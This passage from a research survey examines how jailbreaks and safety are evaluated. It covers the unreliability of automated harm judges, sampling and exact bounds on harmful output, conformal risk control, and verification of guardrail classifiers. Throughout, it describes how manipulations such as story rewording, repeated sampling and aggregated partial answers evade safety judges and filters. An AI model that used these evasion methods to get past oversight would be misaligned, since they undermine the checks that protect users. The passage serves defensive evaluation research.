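When jailbroken models give useless answers, it is partly because jailbreaks make them less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered without them, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

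An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would still have scored at least 0.95 on all three models tested. That figure is probably somewhat high, because taking the highest of 37 automated scores favors responses that the judge scored too high by mistake.

### Errors that depend on style and manipulation

Percent agreement with human labels can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an automated judge of counselling replies agreed with two mental-health experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The result also depends on which person the judge is compared with. In the study with 1,050 responses, the language model Gemini had a kappa of 0.83 with one person and 0.67 with the other.

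In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, then had a language model rewrite every response as a story. A person labelled the stories without seeing the original labels, and each story got the same label as the response it came from. In a separate test, the researchers altered the responses to mislead the judges but left the harmful content in place.

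| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed under the worst of three manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses but missed every harmful one under manipulation. HarmBench held up best in the last column, but a stronger version of one manipulation raised its miss rate to 94%. With only 50 harmful responses, the smaller differences could be due to chance. WildGuard's 2% miss rate on the original responses represents one missed response, and its true miss rate could be as high as about 11%.

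Changing the judge's instructions may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their existing notion of safety.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. It attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 outputs that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People judged 5,205 of them, or 78%, to be harmless. (The paper prints that percentage beside the harmful group, but its description of the ratings fits the counts given here.) The share of false alarms would have been higher if only accurate answers had counted as harmful, as they did for Souly and colleagues.

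On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), where guessing would score 50%. This is consistent with the much better scores in *Know Thy Judge*, because the selection left out everything that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, including most plain refusals, so only the harder cases remained. But those cases matter a great deal for attack success rates, because they are the ones that researchers count as successes.

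False alarms favour attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 times per request and is counted as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If all 10,000 replies were harmless, a judge with a random 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each one would still have a 63% chance of recording a success. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

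Adding judges doesn't reliably prevent errors. On some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, and when three misjudged an output, the fourth usually did too. Franco's requirement that four of five models agree can't remove mistakes the models share, though it should remove isolated ones.

### When harm is rare

A judge's usefulness also depends on how many outputs are harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. Suppose both are 95% and 1% of outputs are harmful. This is a realistic situation, since the rates in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* ranged from 1.5% to 3.1% depending on the model. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge makes these decisions:

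| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The measured rate of harm is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and 84% of the flagged outputs are harmless. A defence that prevented half of the harmful outputs would lower the measured rate only to 5.45%, and one that prevented all of them would lower it to 5%.

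If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can recover the true share $\alpha$ from the measured share $m$:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With the figures above, this gives (0.059 − 0.05)/0.9, or 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the specificity were 96% and the researchers assumed 95%, they would measure 4.9% and estimate a harmful share slightly below zero. *Know Thy Judge* had only 50 harmless responses per judge, far too few to measure specificity to within one percentage point.

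Another remedy is to have people check the 590 flagged outputs, which takes much less work than checking all 10,000. This removes most of the false alarms but does not catch the five harmful outputs that the judge missed.

### Success rates that measure different things

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates would be unsound even with a perfect judge. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Both numbers may be correct, but their difference doesn't show which drug is better.

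One published study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new attack had 392 responses per request, from which a program chose the most promising, while the older attack had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak. They got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one attempt each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

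Some of those 160 requests were not harmful in the first place, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests on political activities, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. A high success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Judges can also make two equally safe systems look different. In a constructed example, half of each system's outputs are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems. The judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful output is 46%. For the second system, the corresponding figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The paper therefore recommends reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

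These objections apply to claims that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another, but not to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists.

### Harm that no single output reveals

A non-expert may not be able to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Rando and colleagues give the example of bomb-making instructions, where a non-expert can't tell working instructions from ones that wouldn't work. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the answers easier to grade and safe to publish, but it excluded the specialist knowledge that most worries developers.

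Even an expert who correctly judges each output on its own can miss harm that is spread over several outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that someone can collect acceptable answers in separate conversations and combine them into something a developer would never have allowed.

They also proved a worst-case limit for judges that see only the output. Suppose a model can write its answer in any reversible code that a user requests. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A judge that doesn't know which codes the user can reverse must then forbid everything or permit everything. The theorem doesn't show that output filters are useless in practice, because real models don't follow such instructions perfectly and a judge may be able to see the user's request.

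Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what an attacker learns over a whole series of answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from $p$ to $p'$, the leakage is

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}$$

If the attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still thinks the answer is very unlikely.

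One experiment compared two automated attackers on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The first gathered partial information by asking seemingly harmless questions, and the second used a conventional jailbreak. On biology, the first attacker gained roughly twice as much information, and a safety filter flagged it less often. On chemistry, its advantage was clear with only one of the two models used as the attacker. Choosing the right option on a test is much easier than causing harm, so the experiment shows that information leaks but not how dangerous the leak is.

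Limiting the leakage would make the model less useful to everyone. One defence in the paper withholds answers at random. If it answers a question only half the time, an honest user who asks that question gets half the benefit on average.

### The case for narrow definitions of harm

Rando and colleagues argue that vague goals such as "harmful output" make progress harder to measure than it was for image classifiers, where a program could compare labels. When a language model judges what counts as harmful, its mistakes affect the results for both attacks and defences. A strong attack can look weak because it also fools the judge. A defence that uses the same judge to block outputs would get a perfect score, even if it let harmful outputs through. Rando and colleagues recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding concentrate on formal, well-defined problems, although they still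 see value in showing that a real system can produce clearly dangerous content.

Some evidence supports the reply that people and programs can grade narrow, well-specified harms consistently. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an automated judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. The specialists in *FUSE* also agreed well when they had a detailed scoring guide. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeping only the 41 topics that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the topics by the judges' accuracy on the same data.

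Some researchers consider jailbreaks a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a model should not explain how to build explosives in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including a set of answers to harmless questions.

The reply is convincing for single outputs, but judges can apply a definition consistently and still miss the harm that matters. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining failure as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every judge could apply that definition without error, though it has nothing to do with safety. Even a sensible narrow definition leaves some disagreement, which becomes a problem when failures are very rare, as it did for Redwood's injury classifiers.

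## Guarantees that use an automated definition of harm

If a program decides what counts as harmful, researchers can prove or bound how often a model's outputs meet that definition, but the result includes the program's mistakes.

### What a count of failures can bound

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from some source and runs the model on each, and the judge flags $x$ of the outputs. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a range calculated from these two numbers that contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would:

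$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

For 42 failures in 50 trials, the interval runs from 71% to 93%.

If nothing fails, the lower end is zero, and the tester can spend the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper end:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 3,000 trials put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a billion needs about 3 billion trials without a failure, which would take 35 days at 1,000 trials a second. Even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms in those trials.

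The interval assumes independent draws from a single source, so it doesn't cover inputs that somebody chooses.

### Randomly sampled conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied the Clopper-Pearson interval to whole conversations. Its method, C3LLM, covers 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has one harmful request and 100 related but milder questions written by language models. The questions form a graph that links those with similar meanings, and a random process picks a sequence of them to ask.

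The study used four such processes. One picks questions regardless of the links and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text. Two follow links through the graph; one can end on any question, and the other ends on a question close to the harmful request. The fourth also follows links, but it chooses the next question based on whether the model refused the last one.

GPT-4o judged the responses, and a conversation counted as a failure if any response in it revealed what the harmful request was meant to obtain. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and process. For each model, the table gives the median lower and upper bounds across scenarios under the process that produced the highest bounds.

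| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% to 82% | 72% to 94% |
| Mistral Large | 55% to 82% | 65% to 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% to 49% | 43% to 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% to 34% | 32% to 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 11% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 1% to 17% | 0.1% to 11% |

The lower bound of just over 70% for DeepSeek-R1 corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. Because this bound is the median across cybercrime scenarios, about half of them had a lower bound at least that high.

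Wang and colleagues also asked each of the 100 questions on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of scenario and process. They conclude that single-question tests underestimate the risk. Part of the gap arises because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. The lower bound exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations by the same margin in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

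If the judge is right, a high lower bound means that harmful conversations are common, so any attacker could run the same random process and expect to succeed within a try or two.

An upper bound applies only to people who choose their questions the way the random process does. A set of 100 questions allows about nine billion five-question conversations with no repeated questions. Under some of the processes, Nova Premier had no failures in the median cybercrime scenario, which gives an upper bound of 7.1% on its failure rate. If all nine billion conversations were equally likely, that bound would still allow up to 640 million harmful ones, and an attacker needs only one. The bound also doesn't cover any question outside the 100.

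The same approach works for other kinds of input. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language for describing random sources of prompts, including the conversation graphs of C3LLM. They used it to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes, and found with high confidence that at least 90% of its answers were unsafe for right turns in the rain. Writing the source as a short program makes it easier to see which inputs a bound covers.

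### Exact bounds for a single prompt

Sampling estimates a language model's probabilities from repeated trials, but anyone who can run the model on their own computer can read them directly. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A program can therefore add up the probabilities of the responses it has checked without any statistical uncertainty.

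*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on this idea. The verifier keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most probable unresolved one. Suppose a model begins its response with "No" 80% of the time, "Yes" 15% of the time and something else 5% of the time. After "No", it stops 90% of the time. After "Yes", it writes a forbidden word 60% of the time. The table shows how the bounds tighten.

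| Forward passes | Confirmed harmless | Confirmed harmful | Unresolved | Bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first token) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 (after "No") | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 (after "Yes") | 72% | 9% | 19% | 9% to 28% |

The upper bound counts everything unresolved as harmful, and the lower bound counts it as harmless. The true probability always lies between them, so the bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that searching the most probable texts first takes as few forward passes as any other order to resolve every text above a given probability. A longer text is never more probable than its own beginning, so this order never extends a text unnecessarily.

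They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, most of them set in contexts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They used existing programs to define failure, with a toxicity classifier for text and a rule-based detector for insecure code. The verifier labelled a prompt "risky" if its failure probability was certainly above 10% and "safe" if it was certainly no higher than 10%.

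| Model | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

"Safe" is a loose label here, since it can apply to a prompt with a failure probability of nearly one in ten. Responses were also at most 32 tokens long. Longer responses spread the probability over far more texts, so more of it stays unresolved.

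On toxicity, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that drew random responses, with fewer forward passes. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the sampling verifier also had to reach certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. That is slow when there are many. The budget of 2,500 forward passes allowed at least 78 responses per prompt. On average, at least 76% of Llama-3.3-70B's output was toxic, and a Clopper-Pearson interval from 78 responses would easily show that such a rate is above 10%. BEAVER's advantage over such an interval is that it removes the small chance of error and can find improbable failures that a sample of 78 would miss.

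The verifier was also applied to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both sometimes drafted code in their reasoning that passed the security check, but 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other led to a final answer with more than a 10% chance of failing the check.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm. Their search favours partial responses whose internal representation resembles that of known harmful responses. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the bound is lower than necessary but still valid, because the program adds up only the exact probabilities of responses that the judge has flagged.

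In one test on a small Llama model, random sampling found no flagged responses and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. With the same amount of computation, the search gave a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a different prompt, the lower bound was 2 in 100 trillion. A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so the size of the bound matters more than whether it is positive. The method can show that a prompt is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

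These tests usually judged harm by checking responses against a list of three words or phrases. One flagged response said that breaking into other people's networks was illegal and then named an ordinary networking tool. A reader might not call that response harmful, even though the arithmetic behind the guarantee is exact.

Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't fully read for most commercial models. A bound for one prompt is also poor evidence about another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts, but 28% of the time for the worst of 25 rewordings.

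Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by running their verifier on randomly drawn prompts and applying a Clopper-Pearson interval to the number of risky ones. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their test of leaked email addresses were risky for every model. Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two methods in a similar way and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. These are again lower bounds on risk, and they still indicate a problem if the attacker chooses the prompt.

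### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a system until its average risk is below a chosen target. The operator measures the risk on a set of calibration examples and adds a margin for chance. The guarantee holds for new examples from the same source, regardless of how the model works internally.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this to a language model with a guardrail classifier. The guardrail checks the text after each complete statement. If it rates the latest statement too risky, the system deletes that statement and generates another. The paper defines an output's risk as one minus the guardrail's own probability that the output is safe.

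If the average risk on $N$ calibration prompts is $\hat R$, one upper bound $r$ on the true average is the solution above $\hat R$ of

$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{r}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-r}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. The method computes a second bound from the binomial distribution and uses whichever is lower. With an average risk of 2% on 500 prompts and $\delta$ = 5%, the result is just under 4%. A second theorem lets the operator test several settings at once by dividing $\delta$ among them. For example, ten settings could each have a 0.5% chance of error.

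Kang and colleagues state the theorem as a bound on the risk of each output, but the proof bounds only the average risk. An average of 4% could mean that four outputs in 100 are certain to be unsafe and the rest are safe.

The tests used harmful requests followed by attack strings. With a target of 10%, every certified setting kept the measured risk below that level. Deleting and rewriting took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results. Generating ten complete answers and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

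The weakness is that the same guardrail chooses the output and measures its risk. If it classifies a harmful story as safe, the system keeps the story and the certificate counts it as safe. The main comparison used ShieldGemma, a guardrail that missed half of the harmful responses in tests by Eiras and colleagues. Independent human labels for the calibration outputs would fix this part of the problem, but a great many would be needed.

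The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration prompts. Kang and colleagues optimised the attack strings in those prompts against the language model without the guardrail, so the bound wouldn't apply if an attacker designed new strings against the complete system.

### When conformal methods can certify nothing

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when such a certificate is impossible. His systems extract information or answer questions, and they may abstain when unsure. Let $\mu$ be the average risk if the system always answers, $\alpha$ the target for the answers it does give, and $p$ the share of inputs it answers. Risk can be at most 1 on the inputs it declines, so

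$$\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A system that is wrong on 24% of its inputs must decline at least 15.6% of them to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. A better statistical method or confidence score cannot lower that minimum.

The formula also applies to harm. In the median cybercrime scenario under its worst process, about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's conversations failed. To reduce the failure rate among answered conversations to 10% by refusing alone, it would have to refuse at least 83% of all conversations. C-SafeGen can also lower the rate by replacing bad answers with better ones. But an attacker can raise $\mu$, the failure rate before refusals, by sending only attacks, so an operator can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

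A system can also meet the target risk without enough data to certify it. The simplest of Kotte's bounds adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured risk, where $n$ is the number of answered calibration examples. With $\delta$ = 10% and a target of 10%, the margin alone exceeds the target when $n$ is less than 150, so the bound can't certify the system even if every answer is right. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, this bound certified 51, and the most sensitive alternative certified 80.

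Changing the source of the inputs is the most serious problem for safety. Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and ran them on another in 16 cases where the risk exceeded the target. The risk of the answers missed the target in 14 of them. A common remedy, adjusting the threshold as results come in, failed for every step size he tried. A stricter monitor correctly did not certify any of the 16, but it must be given the correct answer after every input, which is rarely available for a deployed chatbot.

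### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

If $n$ trials produce no failures, they bound the failure rate only to below about $3/n$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures rarer than that. They measure how likely each query is to produce a bad output, even if it hasn't yet, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

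Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, a result from the theory of extreme values suggests that

$$-\log Q(n)=K\,n^{-c}$$

for some constants $K$ and $c$. With each tenfold increase in $n$, the negative logarithm then shrinks by the same factor. Suppose it falls from 6 to 4, counting in powers of ten, when the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78.

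| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues estimated the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. For requests for 19 dangerous substances, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the total risk across many queries can be high even when no single query is very risky.

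In most of these experiments, "harmful output" meant one particular sentence, whose probability can be computed in a single forward pass. This definition underestimates the risk because a model can convey the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team generated many responses to each query and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

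Angell and colleagues make it cheaper to measure the probability of any output that a judge calls harmful. They generate responses with a deliberately less safe copy of the model and then correct for the difference. If $q(x)$ is the copy's probability of writing response $x$, $p(x)$ is the original's and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

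If the copy writes a harmful response 20% of the time and the original writes it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005. With this correction, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The estimate has no guaranteed margin of error. If the copy rarely produces a kind of harm that the original sometimes does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

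A single response per question is a weak test. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions on the first attempt, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per question. With that many attempts, some of the increase could come from the judge mislabelling harmless answers as harmful.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the questions at random, so most questions in the second group closely resembled some in the first. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and they forecast risk for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Neither study covers an attacker who learns from the model's responses and changes the queries.

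### Verifying a region inside a guardrail classifier

Since no simple distance between texts tracks harm, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define the inputs to check by their position inside the classifier. A guardrail classifier converts a prompt into a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and its last layer turns the list into a score:

$$f(x)=\sigma(z),\qquad z=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

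Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. The classifier blocks a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues collect the lists for many known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, so that each $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. They then ask whether the classifier would block every point in the box.

Checking one corner is enough. Because $\sigma$ always rises, the lowest score occurs where $z$ is lowest. Each number $x_i$ affects only its own term in the sum, so every term can take its minimum independently. If $w_i$ is positive, that minimum is at $l_i$. If $w_i$ is negative, it is at $u_i$. The lowest value in the box is therefore

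$$z_{\min}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)+b$$

and the whole box passes if $\sigma(z_{\min})>\tau$.

For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute $z=2x_1-x_2+0.5$ and use the sigmoid of $z$ as its score. A box of inputs passes if every score in it is above a threshold of 0.5. If $x_1$ runs from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 2, the score is lowest at (1, 2), where $z$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so the box passes. If $x_2$ can reach 4, the score is lowest at (1, 4), where $z$ is −1.5 and the score is 0.18, so the box fails.

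Suppose the harmful prompts behind the larger box lie at (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4). At all three points $z$ is 2.5 and the score is 0.92, so the classifier blocks them all. No harmful prompt lies at the failing corner, which combines a low $x_1$ with a high $x_2$. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to follow the data, which in this example would shrink it to a line that passes. But even a rotated box has far more corners than there are prompts when it has many dimensions. A box in 100 dimensions has about $10^{30}$ corners, and these classifiers use hundreds or thousands of dimensions. There may be no text that produces the numbers at a failing corner, and no known method can convert those numbers back into text to find out.

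### Failed boxes and partial coverage

Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew the boxes around 10,000 harmful prompts. Every box test failed, whether they used one box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts.

At least some of the failures correspond to real mistakes. The Llama classifier scored one harmful prompt at 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80, and the other two classifiers made similar mistakes. A single box around all the prompts includes the misclassified ones, so it was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same weakness without any geometry. The result is still a useful warning about small tests, because the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in its evaluation.

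Even a successful proof would have left out many harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues built one box per model from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested it on 100 others. The Llama box contained only 23% of them, and the GPT-2 box contained 83%. They take this to mean that the larger model spreads harmful prompts over a wider region, but some of the difference probably comes from the number of dimensions alone. On any one dimension, a new prompt has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier ones. Llama's lists have 4,096 numbers, one per dimension, so if the dimensions were independent, only 44% of new prompts would fall inside the range on all of them.

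Alternatively, the team models the harmful prompts with a Gaussian mixture, which is a mixture of bell curves in $d$ dimensions. Since $z$ is a weighted sum, each component of the mixture gives an ordinary bell curve for $z$, and the share above the threshold is easy to calculate. If $z$ had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold score of 0.5 ($z = 0$) would catch 89%. The table compares this calculated coverage with the share of the 100 evaluation prompts that each classifier caught.

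| Classifier | Evaluation prompts caught | Mixture coverage | Mixture coverage at a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

The stricter threshold blocks more prompts, including harmless ones. In the evaluation, BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts and GPT-2 flagged 83.

Kezins and colleagues call the coverage figures probabilistic certificates, but the figures are only as reliable as the mixture's fit to real prompts. The fit looks poor for Llama and BERT. If the 100 evaluation prompts were a random sample of the same kind of text, Llama's true detection rate should be at least 97%, well above 80%. The team also had to use a mixture for Llama that ignores how the numbers vary together, so the mixture probably places many imaginary prompts where real ones never occur.

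The proof also covers only what happens after the classifier converts the text into numbers. An attacker who rewords a harmful request may move its numbers outside the box or into a low-density part of the mixture, and neither calculation limits how far rewording can move them.

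## Experiments on whether robustness carries over to other attacks

Attackers can use a different kind of attack from the one a defender prepared for. Researchers therefore train a model against one kind of attack and test it with another to measure how much protection remains. If robustness carried over fully, defenders could train only on the attacks that are easiest to generate and get the same protection against the rest.

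### Rotated and shifted images

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The photographs in the table are from CIFAR-10.

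| Network | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| Digits, trained on rotations and shifts | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Photographs, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
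| Photographs, trained on rotations and shifts | 91.0% | 92.1% | 71.2% |

Training against small pixel changes made the digit network much easier to fool with combined rotations and shifts. The worst shift alone cut its accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network, while the worst rotation alone did no more harm than it did to the ordinary network. On photographs, the same training raised accuracy under rotations and shifts by about three percentage points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by twelve. Training on rotations and shifts worked far better, so the networks could learn to handle them.

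The usual method of finding attacks didn't carry over either. Inside a norm ball, attacks succeed by repeatedly changing the image in whichever direction most increases the network's loss. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for bad rotations this way, the ordinary photograph network kept 62.7% accuracy, but it kept only 2.8% when they tried every combination. A tester who relied on the usual method would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

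### Conflicts between norms

Robustness can also fail to carry over from one norm to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained digit classifiers against attacks measured in three norms, including $L_1$, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. The table shows accuracy under attack, and the last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

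| Trained against | $L_\infty$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| $L_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| The strongest of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A network that matched each specialist could reach 71.8% in the last column, but the network trained on all three norms reached only 52.4%. The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, where a network trained against $L_1$ attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks. A network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under those attacks and 16.4% under $L_1$ attacks.

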